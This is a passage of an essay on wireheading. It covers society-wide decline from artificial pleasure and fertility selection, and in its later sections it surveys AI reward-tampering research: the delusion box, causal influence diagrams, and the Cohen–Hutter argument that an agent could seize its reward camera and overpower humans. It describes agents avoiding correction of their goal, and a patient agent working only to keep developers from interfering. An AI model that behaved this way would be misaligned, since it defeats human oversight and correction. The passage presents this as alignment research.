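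The essay argues that organisms have no outside designer and that mood is the organism's own evaluation of how it is doing. On this view, raising the set point changes that evaluation directly, and there is no true goal behind the evaluation for the change to go against. The essay adds that curing malaria doesn't count as wireheading just because a good life involves more than health.

The strongest objection to this reply does not depend on a designer either. People have goals of their own about the world, and they use their feelings to judge how those goals are going. Suppose a father's mood normally falls by 10 points when his daughter is ill, and a genetic change leaves him at +15 when she is well and +14 when she is ill. If asked, he would say he cares about her as much as ever, but he worries and visits less. By his own standard something has gone wrong, because he relied on his mood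 to judge how she was doing, and it now barely changes when she is ill. The gap between a goal and its measure, which the essay finds only in machines, exists in anyone who cares about something besides how they feel. Malaria is a poor comparison because a father does not use a fever to judge how his daughter is doing.

This objection would not apply if the father fell from +15 to +5, so it counts against a badly made set point, not against every raised one. The essay partly accepts the objection. It says that a change that increased liking while removing wanting would be wireheading "in the problematic sense", and that engineers should leave motivation intact. But no known gene shifts the whole scale evenly. Cameron's variants dulled pain and fear in particular, and the dopamine mutation in mice raised only wanting.

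Suppose someone found a way to shift it evenly, and adults could then adjust their own settings. Pearce wonders who would keep accepting dips in mood once they were optional, since every dip feels worse than its absence. A person who judged the next adjustment only by how it felt would remove the dips and end up at the fixed maximum. The father would keep his dips if he judged the change by his present concern for his daughter. Pearce does not claim to know which choice people would make, but he allows that his distant descendants may live in unbroken rapture while machines do the dull and unpleasant work.

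## Whole societies that turn to artificial pleasure

If only some people wirehead, the rest keep working and having children, and selection can favour them. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, consider what might happen if almost everyone gained access to extremely strong pleasure within a few years.

### How a society could decline

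Their account starts with supply. Police can seize drugs in transit, but they can't intercept a pleasure that people make at home. In 2015 biologists engineered yeast to produce hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller, and a home brewer could in principle grow a similar strain. Some dangerous pleasures need only instructions. In the "choking game", teenagers cut off their own air for a brief high, and it killed at least 82 young people in the United States between 1995 and 2007. If brain implants become common, people might need only instructions for changing the implants' settings.

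The pleasure would also have to spread before people learned to fear it. If it killed users within days, others would stay away, and if it harmed them very slowly, societies would have time to adapt. Turchin and Denkenberger worry most about something that seems harmless at first, tempts users to keep raising the dose, and gives them a reason to recruit their friends. Users would then stop working, neglect their health and have fewer children. Automation could make this worse, because people living on a basic income would have a lot of free time and look for cheap ways to fill it. If enough people became users, society might collapse and leave the survivors exposed to other disasters.

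The yeast and the choking game are real, but no known drug or device has all of these properties. The collapse is conjecture. The 2015 yeast made so little hydrocodone that one dose would have taken thousands of litres of yeast culture. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that addiction has never caused a global catastrophe, that most people avoid hard drugs they could obtain, and that wireheading alone is very unlikely to cause extinction. People enjoy different things, which makes it hard for one pleasure to capture them all. Turchin and Denkenberger also wrongly give East Asians as an example of people who lack enzymes adapted to alcohol. Many East Asians carry the gene variants that protect against alcoholism.

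Falling births would shrink a population more surely than overdoses. Opioids killed about 49,000 Americans in 2017, but nearly four million were born that year, so even ten times as many opioid deaths would not have made the population fall. A stable population needs about 2.1 children per woman. If women have 1.5 instead, each generation is 29% smaller than the last, and after ten generations only 3% or 4% of the original number remain. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that fertility rates already normal in much of the world would cause a faster and deeper decline than most people realise. Their argument concerns ordinary low fertility rather than wireheading, but it implies that an artificial pleasure could shrink a society without incapacitating anyone, just by making people slightly less inclined to have children.

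Turchin and Denkenberger concede that natural selection would probably counteract the decline, since some people would be reluctant to take up the new pleasure and their descendants would replace the rest. They are unsure whether humanity would have enough time for this to happen.

### Why the galaxy might be silent

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, thinks that intelligent aliens may have faced the same danger and become addicted to computer games. This is his answer to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 why nobody had met any aliens, given that an intelligent species could colonise the galaxy in a few million years.

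Miller reasons that evolved minds pursue cues that used to go with reproductive success, such as sweet food and attractive mates, because they cannot pursue reproductive success directly. Technology can supply these cues through substitutes that are easier to get than the real thing. A soft drink costs less than fresh juice, and watching *Friends* takes less effort than maintaining friendships. Miller calls this "fitness-faking" and thinks that it improves much faster than resistance to it evolves. Most technological species would therefore spend more and more time on their pleasures and less on their children, until they died out. His examples are mostly reward hacking rather than wireheading, but selection would act equally against gaming and electrode use if both reduced the number of children by the same amount.

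Miller's evidence is thin. He suggests that the printing press led people to read more novels and have fewer children, but Gutenberg's press dates from about 1450, and birth rates in most of Europe did not begin their lasting fall until the nineteenth century. He also infers that invention has moved from physical reality to entertainment, because the companies receiving the most patents in 2005 included IBM, Canon and Sony but not Boeing. But IBM and Canon sold a great deal of office equipment, which is not entertainment.

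Miller then undermines his own answer to Fermi. Because personality is partly heritable, he argues, some lineages might resist temptation and evolve more self-control, along with a horror of drugs, virtual entertainment and contraception. He thinks this is already happening among Christian and Muslim fundamentalists and anti-consumerist activists, who will "inherit the earth". But if resistant lineages usually survive, their descendants could still build spaceships, and one such species would be enough to fill the galaxy. Miller's explanation works only if temptation eliminates nearly every lineage on nearly every planet, or if the survivors have no interest in space. The silence would be just as easy to explain if intelligent life were very rare, a possibility he also mentions.

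### Large families and the children who leave them

Nobody can check what happened to the aliens, but there is evidence about whether groups with large families are taking over on Earth. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposed birth control, which found that women had nine children on average. *Political Attitude and Fertility* reports a smaller difference among Americans in general, with political moderates having about 17% more children than extreme liberals of similar age, income, education and churchgoing. Small families don't seem to make up the difference in later generations. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, found that in modern Sweden the descendants of small families were better off but fewer.

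For large families to become dominant, children must also resemble their parents in family size. On average they do, but only weakly. According to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, each additional brother or sister goes with about 4% more children of one's own. The link may also be weakening in France, where *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found it only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born some 35 years earlier. Most studies of other rich countries, however, have found it steady or growing.

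Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, argue that even a modest resemblance is enough to raise birth rates. They use a standard formula from animal breeding:

change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, h² is the share of the variation in family size that is due to genes, and θ is the average number of children in a child's family, including that child. θ exceeds f because each large family adds more children to the average. If one woman has one child and another has five, f is 3 and θ is (1 + 25)/6, or about 4.3.

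Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce, which makes θ equal to f + 1. They set h² at 0.3, near the middle of the estimates from twin and family studies. In their model, fertility in countries that have already shifted to small families therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, whatever its starting level, and never stops rising. For the end of the century, the model projects a world average of 2.21 children per woman and a population of 12.4 billion, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion in the United Nations' model.

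The weakness of this forecast is that its formula has no term for cultural changes that can lower everyone's fertility at once. Collins and Page acknowledge that cultural change could alter the outcome, and so far it has. Their model has fertility in rich countries rising by 0.05 children per woman every five years, but in the United States it fell from about 1.84 in 2015 to about 1.6 in 2024. A decade of data cannot refute a forecast for 2100, but it does show that culture can easily lower fertility faster than selection of this strength raises it.

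Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, make a more general objection. A group with large families can lose so many of its children to the surrounding culture that it shrinks anyway. If nobody joins from outside, it grows only when

p × F > 1,

where F is the number of daughters per woman and p is the share of daughters who go on to have large families themselves. Taking 2.1 children per woman as replacement level gives the share that each kind of group must keep.

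| Children per woman | Share who must stay for the group to grow |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 84% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 35% |
| 9 | 23% |

Converts to a high-fertility group do not necessarily stop a population from shrinking. In a hypothetical example from Arenberg and colleagues, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80% of those daughters stay in the group. Other women average 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group. Although daughters closely resemble their mothers, the population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

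Real-world figures are discouraging for moderately religious groups. In the United States, religious women have more children than non-religious women, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. The review *Fertility in Advanced Societies* cites research in which parents influenced their children's childbearing only through the child's own religiosity, so a child who loses the faith probably won't follow the parents' pattern of childbearing either. Fertility is also falling where it is still high. Arenberg and colleagues found a decline in 46 of 48 mostly poor and middle-income countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women they studied, divided by region, religion, education and type of settlement.

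A few strict sects are different. Amish women in North America have around six children, and scholars usually estimate that at least 85% of those children join the church as adults, far more than the 35% needed to keep the population steady. There are roughly 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles about every 20 years. If that continued while everyone else had 1.5 children per woman, the Amish would match the rest of humanity in about 215 years, at some 700 million people each. The calculation shows how quickly a resistant minority could take over, but its assumptions are unlikely to hold for two centuries. Hutterite families have shrunk considerably since the 1953 study, and the Amish would run short of farmland and of outsiders to trade with.

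A steady supply of new temptations could also keep fertility low. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models people who inherit a preference for large or small families but can copy the way of life of anyone around them. According to the summary in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small families. Otherwise, people who are immune to the existing ones take over. Miller's entertainment industry could supply such inventions, since a lineage that is immune to television may not be immune to the next form of entertainment. This link between the two theories is conjecture, but it would explain how a society could keep declining while selection continued.

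In *How Long Will Population Fall?* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson finds it suspicious that selection did not visibly reverse the centuries-long declines of the ancient Greek and Roman empires. This is weak evidence because records from those societies are poor. Vogl, an economist who studies fertility, found signs that the resemblance between parents and children pushes birth rates up as they approach replacement level, but Arenberg and colleagues cite his later work as showing that the effect has historically been small.

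None of this research shows that artificial pleasures cause people to have fewer children. Contraception, schooling, housing costs and women's careers may matter far more. The Amish restrict television and computers by rule, so their children mostly grow up without them, and the Amish are therefore not evidence that anyone has evolved resistance to entertainment. If the children who leave the community are the ones most attracted to outside pleasures, those who stay could gradually come to differ in temperament, but that is a guess.

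### What else competition would remove

Bostrom, a philosopher, asks what would be left if the fittest lineages did win. He notes that people now have far fewer descendants than they could. A man who wanted as many as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does. Bostrom attributes this to a mismatch between desires that evolved long ago and a world with contraception and welfare. He expects that if technology stood still, people would evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control.

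Selection would be much faster among uploads, which are hypothetical computer copies of human minds. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the population might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so income per upload would fall until each earned barely enough to keep running. Any upload that spent time on jokes, music or friendship would lose out to copies that only worked. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads save money by hiring specialised modules to do arithmetic, talk and finally make decisions for them, until the economy is rich and complex but nobody in it is conscious.

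Selection acts on the number of descendants, regardless of whether a pleasure is worthwhile. If spending a thousand hours a year with either an electrode or a violin led someone to have one fewer child, selection would remove both tastes equally fast. Tomasik, drawing on Bostrom, similarly argues that many human values would put us at a disadvantage against a species without them. Competition strong enough to eliminate wireheading could therefore also eliminate much of what people fear losing to it. Large families may already be bringing changes that many people would regret. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* reports that people with less egalitarian views about men and women tend to have more children and pass on their views.

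Some pleasures might survive because they are useful. Dancing and wit can show a potential mate that someone is healthy and clever, and they are hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that this usefulness would protect such pleasures among uploaded minds, which need no mates and could hire an auditor to inspect each other's abilities directly. Displays that are hard to fake can also be ugly or wasteful, like the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in north-western America competed by destroying their own property.

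Bostrom's picture of endless drudgery may be too bleak about the workers' happiness. Raising an agent's whole mood scale need not change its behaviour, so selection need not favour miserable workers over contented ones. It might even favour uploads that love correcting the eighth decimal place of an accounting figure. Such a world would have lost friendship, music and play, but not necessarily happiness. How bad it would be depends on whether those activities have value beyond the pleasure they give.

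Bostrom argues that only coordination could protect the activities people value. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One taxes hard work to make room for music and grows by 2% a year, while the other grows by 3%. After a century the first country has 27% of their combined output, and after five centuries less than 1%. He concludes that protection within one country fails because selection resumes between countries. He thinks only a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making power, could tax drudgery and subsidise everything else without falling behind a rival. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

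The musical country in this example grows seven times richer over a century. Its shrinking share of total wealth threatens its survival only if the other country can seize what it has. Bostrom distinguishes dying out from becoming a smaller part of a larger whole, but he counts both as disasters, because in the second case the hard workers take up land, energy and eventually planets that others could have used better. That is a value judgement, and someone who cares mainly about music surviving could reject it. Bostrom does not claim that any of his scenarios is the likely outcome, and he warns that a singleton could turn into a permanent tyranny.

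### When selection can't end wireheading

Selection might still work even if everyone in a society met the same overwhelming pleasure within one generation, leaving no unexposed neighbours to replace them. If the pleasure left every susceptible person childless, almost all of the next generation would have resistant parents, and the change would not take the thousands of years that a gene with a small advantage needs. The danger is that too few people would remain. If 1% of eight billion people resisted, 80 million would survive, about the population of Germany. If one in a million did, only 8,000 would survive, scattered across the world and without working power stations. About five in six Americans who had tried cocaine never became dependent on it, which suggests that the resistant share would be high, but nobody knows whether this would hold for a much stronger pleasure. Resistant people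 would also have to be able to pass their resistance on to their children.

Machines that feed and nurse wireheads would keep them alive without giving them descendants. As long as other people had children, wireheads would become a smaller part of the population. Selection against wireheading would stop only if machines also produced and raised the wireheads' children, so that wireheads left as many descendants as other people.

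Very long lives have a similar effect. Wireheads who never aged would not disappear, but they could become a tiny minority. If the two groups started out equal in number and the non-wireheads increased by 1% a year, they would outnumber the wireheads by about 20,000 to one after a thousand years. If the planet were full, or if a government controlled births as Pearce expects, the non-wireheads could not increase and the wireheads' share of the population would stay the same.

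A singleton, a single power governing the world, would end competition. Bostrom wants one because it could protect music from selection, but it could protect wireheading in the same way, and no rival could take over if it chose badly. The outcome would depend on the goals of whoever was in charge. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a world-governing AI that wireheads everyone in the mistaken belief that this is what people want. They also imagine one that raises its own reward to the maximum and stops working, which would probably shut down the robots and medical implants under its control.

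## An ideal reward-maximising agent that can alter its own reward signal

Theorists can work out on paper whether an idealised machine would wirehead. They usually start with AIXI, an imaginary agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out the full calculation, so AIXI cannot be built. But it did not evolve, has no competitors and always takes the action it calculates to be best, so theorists can use agents like it to study whether design alone prevents wireheading.

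According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control the channel that delivers its reward and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) made a similar argument with a formal model and extended it to agents that do not seek reward.

### The delusion box

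Normally an agent acts, the environment produces an observation, and the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau's delusion box sits between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box, which runs the observation through that program before the agent sees it. The starting program leaves the observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that ignores the world and outputs anything the agent likes. The box stands for any shortcut within an agent's reach, such as altering the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to suspect that the box exists, and at first they also assume that the agent cannot die.

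They compared four agents that plan in the same way but have different goals. The reward-seeking agent receives a number between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It programs the box to replace that number with 1 and to let everything else through. It doesn't need to be certain that the box is real. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because it pays 1 if the box is real and at worst nothing if it isn't. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. The box therefore wins once

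P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 from honest work will turn to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of it, and one that earns 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure. The formula uses worst-case assumptions, so the agent could switch earlier.

The goal-seeking agent gets 1 point for reaching its goal, which it can do only once. The point loses half its value with each step of delay. This agent also uses the box, because Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of observations. Suppose a robot has to climb a hill, and success means a certain sequence of camera images. The climb takes 10 steps, but the box can show the images in 2. Because the box saves 8 steps, it is worth trying if the agent thinks the probability that it works is above 2^(2 − 10), or 1 in 256.

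The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It keeps making wrong predictions about the real world, so it programs the box to produce a simple sequence and predicts that instead.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the delusion box alone. It aims to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Because the agent writes the box's output itself, that output can teach it at most that it has a delusion box, and it learns more by observing the complicated world outside.

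Ring and Orseau note that the reward-seeking agent resembles a drug user, except that it can still reason and see the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves because they replace their observations, not just a reward signal. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an idealised version that already knows its environment.

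They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. It may be the best of these four at continuing to observe the real world, but it would serve people poorly. Once it understands a disease, it has no reason to cure it, and it might take apart something people value to find out how it works. The goal-seeking agent's failure is more useful to a designer because it is the mistake Tyler illustrated with thermometers in liquid nitrogen.

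### Ten points a step for doing nothing

Suppose labour earns 1 point per step, while the box shows 10 points per step and achieves nothing. A reward-maximiser that discounts each later step by a factor γ of 0.9 values labour forever at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the box forever at 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so it prefers the box. An agent that counts only work done values labour at 10 and the box at 0, however many points the box shows.

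Now suppose the box kills its user with probability one half after each step. The agent discounts later rewards for the risk of death as well as for delay, so each step counts 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, times as much as the one before. The box is worth 10/(1 − 0.45), or about 18. The agent still chooses it over labour, although its chance of surviving ten steps is less than 1 in 1,000.

Fear of death has more effect on a patient agent, which has more future reward to lose.

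| Discount factor γ | Labour | Safe box | Box with a 50% risk of death per step | Risk per step at which the box only equals labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 18.2 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 | 19.8 | 9.1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.9% |

With γ at 0.9, the box is worth as much as a lifetime of work even if it is certain to kill the agent after the first step. With γ at 0.99, the agent refuses a box that carries a 50% risk. But if it could make the box safe in 20 steps without reward and then use it forever, the plan would be worth 1,000 × 0.99²⁰, or about 818, against 100 for work. The risk of death alone is therefore a weak safeguard, because it doesn't deter impatient agents and it gives patient ones a reason to remove whatever might kill them.

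Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion when their agents can die. In this version, the environment can read and overwrite an agent's code, and it may replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. A reward-seeking agent with a box gets full reward on every step as long as its code stays intact. Ring and Orseau argue that, under these conditions, the ideal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

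The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face more difficulty because the box hides threats from them. A goal-seeking agent might first get to safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then switch on the box. It might instead pursue the goal for real, if that is less dangerous.

This weakens the selection argument for machines. That argument expects developers to scrap an AI that stops working, but a patient reward-maximiser would treat the developers as a threat to its control of its reward signal. It could keep working for as long as that stopped them from interfering, so selection would remove only the agents that wirehead carelessly.

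### Scoring the world instead of the observation

A designer should aim for an agent that values the box at 0, but still has to make "work done" part of the agent's goal. In a 2012 paper, Hibbard proposed doing this with what he called a model-based utility function. The agent builds a model of its environment from its observations and past actions, and the utility function scores the state of the world according to that model. Suppose the agent considers programming the box to display ten finished jobs. Its model includes the box and the program it would write, so it predicts that no job will be finished and gives the plan 0. An agent that scored its observations would instead treat the displayed jobs as finished.

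Hibbard uses himself as an example. He says he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, which he values now. The example also relies on current-goal evaluation, since he judges the change by his present motives. A model-based utility function does not guarantee such evaluation, because an agent with an accurate model could still make Tomasik's mistake of judging a rewrite of its code using the rewritten code.

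Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace current-goal evaluation to Schmidhuber's 2007 design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the states of the world at later steps, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the reward functions in force at those steps. A standard agent that is planning now, at step 0, maximises

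R₁(S₁) + R₂(S₂) + R₃(S₃) + …

and an agent with current-goal evaluation maximises

R₀(S₁) + R₀(S₂) + R₀(S₃) + …

A standard agent can raise its total by changing the later reward functions. The second sum does not include those functions, so changing them adds nothing directly. If the labourer could rewrite its reward function to give 10 points a step for sitting still, that plan would score 100 under the standard formula and 0 under the other.

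### Rocks, diamonds and two ways to tamper

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two problems. An agent may change the reward function itself, or it may leave the function alone and feed it false information. To show how a program might change its reward function, they cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set the score directly. Their example of false inputs is a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is also a case of false inputs.

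A game on a small grid illustrates the problems. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the user wants diamonds. The reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds by mistake, but it is corrected if the agent passes the user. Two other squares let the agent change the reward for each type of object. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. With two rocks and one diamond in the goal area, it receives 3 points, while the user's intended function would have given it −1.

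Current-goal evaluation stops the agent from touching the switches, but whether it accepts the user's correction depends on how it plans. One version takes into account that a different goal would change its later actions. It starts out rewarded for rocks and foresees that passing the user would turn it into a diamond collector, so it keeps away from the user and goes on gathering rocks. Another version plans as if its present goal would guide all its future actions, whatever happens to its reward function. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

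Neither version is better in every situation. An agent that foresees changes to its goal will guard against accidental changes, but also against its maker's attempts to correct a mistaken goal. Everitt and colleagues suggest that common learning methods may already tend toward one version or the other. SARSA learns the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, so it may tend to take later changes into account. Q-learning calculates that value as if the best action will follow, so it may tend to ignore such changes.

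### Reading incentives from a diagram

These results come from causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. An arrow from one item to another means the first can affect the second. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards.

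For a standard agent, one path runs

action → later reward function → later reward,

so the agent may gain by tampering. Current-goal evaluation removes the last arrow, because later reward functions no longer determine the rewards that count. If the agent allows for changes in its own behaviour, a longer path remains:

action → later reward function → later action → later state of the world → reward by the present function.

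This path explains why the rock collector avoids the user. If the agent ignores such changes, the path disappears too. An incentive can exist only where there is a path, though a path does not guarantee one.

The proof holds only if its diagram is accurate. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. This assumption fails if other people can inspect the function, because an agent might then change it to convince them of its willingness to cooperate. For the agent that takes later changes into account, they also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction. Finally, they assume that the function rewards only states of the world, and gives no reward for keeping or changing the function itself.

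Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that learn what the user wants. In direct learning, the agent treats the user's instructions as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal. Changing the instructions wouldn't change that goal, so the agent can't gain by it. The agent may still have an incentive to get more evidence, and they warn that it might forcibly interrogate the user. In a different design, the agent predicts what goal the user would have given it if it had followed some harmless policy throughout, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then pursues that goal.

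False inputs need a separate remedy, which another version of the grid game illustrates. The agent sees only four squares, and by visiting a certain square it can add a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a small picture to the camera lens. An agent that scores its observations covers all four squares with fake diamonds and goes to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's solution, which is to score the agent's beliefs instead. The agent believes the added diamonds are fake, so they earn no reward.

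| Design | Incentive that may remain | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward-maximiser | Change the reward function or its inputs | Nothing beyond an ordinary reward |
| Current-goal evaluation that allows for later changes | Keep the present reward function, even a mistaken one | A reward function that neither affects nor reveals anything about the world by itself |
| Current-goal evaluation that ignores later changes | None to change or keep the reward function | A reward function that affects the world only through the agent's actions |
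| Learning the goal from the user's instructions | Get more information, possibly by force | A correct account of how instructions relate to what the user wants |
| Using the goal the user would have given under a harmless policy | Find out more about what the user would have said | Accurate predictions about events that did not happen |
| Scoring beliefs instead of observations | None to change how beliefs form, if the agent ignores later changes | A reward function that interprets beliefs correctly |

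In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a plain-language post on the same work, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter say their aim is that developers should not have to guess which agents are safe. The diagrams partly achieve this by replacing a general hope that a clever agent will understand the purpose of its goal with a list of assumptions that an engineer can check. But in 2021 Everitt and colleagues still named turning their agent designs into practical, large-scale learning methods as the next step.

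Like Tyler, they doubt that protecting the reward signal would stop a sufficiently capable agent from tampering with it, so they try to remove the agent's reason to do so.

### Protecting the wrong goal

An agent with no incentive to tamper can still do a great deal of harm if its reward function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave open how to specify a good one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe one common reason this is difficult. People often reward what they believe will lead to what they want, so their reward functions mix ends with means. Suppose a hospital wants healthy patients. It rewards an AI for recoveries, but also for the number of tests it orders, because its managers believe that testing helps. The AI may then order tests that harm patients. If it also protects its present goal, the managers will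 have trouble correcting their mistake.

An agent that learns its goal from instructions also needs a rule for interpreting them, such as "people usually choose what they want". The designer has to supply this rule because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent never observes the user's true goal and so cannot check the rule against experience. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

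Scoring beliefs is also difficult because whoever writes the reward function has to know how the agent represents them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One version of its model might record this as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the earlier version would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

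The agent's beliefs can also be false. Hibbard accepts that his proposal needs an accurate model, but he thinks an agent without one will have simpler problems than wireheading. He says that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. A developer would notice errors that obvious, but an agent that doesn't make them may still be wrong about something its training never tested, such as whether patients who report no pain are well.

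In the grid game, the agent can remove its fake diamonds and see the real ones again, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict observations. If nothing the agent could observe would reveal the difference between real and fake diamonds, representing that difference would not improve the model's predictions. The agent would then believe the fake diamonds were real, and a reward based on its beliefs would count them.

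### How an agent could learn to want the camera

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that the difficulty of telling a goal from its measurement could lead to catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter later summarised the argument for a general audience in The Decoder. In their example, a magic box shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives the reading as its reward. In outline, the argument has six premises.

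1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about what determines its reward. In every past case the reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so it considers both explanations.
2. It has no strong built-in conviction in favour of the box.
3. It plans rationally, so it will test the two explanations when the expected benefit is greater than the cost.
4. A test is cheap. The agent can write a number on a piece of paper and hold it in front of the camera.
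5. There is some way for the agent to gain enough power to secure the camera.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people who tried to stop it.

When the test rewards the agent with the number on the paper, the agent learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees, and from then on it tries to control that. It always has a use for more energy, which can further reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a human will damage the camera. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, and would lose.

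A slight suspicion is enough to justify the test. Suppose the box normally shows 0.6 and the agent gives the camera explanation only a 1% chance. It writes "1" on the paper. If its reward follows the box, it still gets 0.6 and loses almost nothing. If its reward follows the camera, it can get an extra 0.4 on every later step, which is worth about 40 points with γ at 0.99. The expected gain is 1% of 40, or 0.4, so the test is worthwhile unless the agent loses more than about two-thirds of an ordinary step's reward by running it. A designer who wanted to prevent the test would have to make the agent almost certain of the box explanation from the start, or make it lose more reward by testing.

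The premise about innate conviction is weaker than it looks, because a current-goal evaluator whose reward function is a known piece of code does not have to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. It can apply the function to an imagined future, and if the function scores beliefs about the state of the world, the piece of paper is worth nothing. Cohen and Hutter's argument applies most strongly to agents whose only evidence about their goal is the reward itself, which is how standard reinforcement learning theory describes agents.

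The conclusion about energy also holds only if the agent plans far ahead. With γ at 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of a reward now, so the agent has little reason to build a fortress against asteroids. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments might ban long-term planning agents that use extensive computation in environments that include people. Cohen and Hutter say they are assuming that such an agent could gain the necessary power and would win any contest with humans.

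Cohen and his co-authors also ask engineers to design advanced agents that break one of the premises. One candidate is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which is in the reading Cohen recommends alongside Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview about the paper. Instead of taking the single best action, a quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions that an ordinary, trusted policy might take. If the trusted policy would interfere with the camera once in a million choices, the quantilizer would do so at most once in ten thousand. It is safer than a maximiser because it gives up some performance, and a company competing with others might not accept that loss.

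### Whether training produces reward-seekers

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that most of this reasoning starts from a false premise. He grants that AIXI, which is defined to seek reward, would wirehead, but he doubts that trained systems resemble it. In his account, reward changes an agent's habits during training, and the agent need not want the reward or even represent it.

Turner had in mind methods that adjust a neural network directly, without having it predict future rewards. After each action, such a method applies something like

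new settings = old settings + α × reward × (the change that makes that action more likely),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Reward appears in the training rule as a multiplier. Nothing in the rule requires the network to contain a goal of making that multiplier large.

Turner's example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a reward button whenever it does so. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens whatever led it to pick up the rubbish. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and it would then put away less rubbish. A robot that has come to care about rubbish has no reason to do that. Turner thinks people mostly avoid wireheading because they too learn to care about things, such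 as dogs, and can see that wireheading would make them stop caring.

Everitt and colleagues asked how to build an agent that uses current-goal evaluation, meaning that it judges the future by its present goals. Turner expects ordinary training to produce such an agent without anyone designing it.

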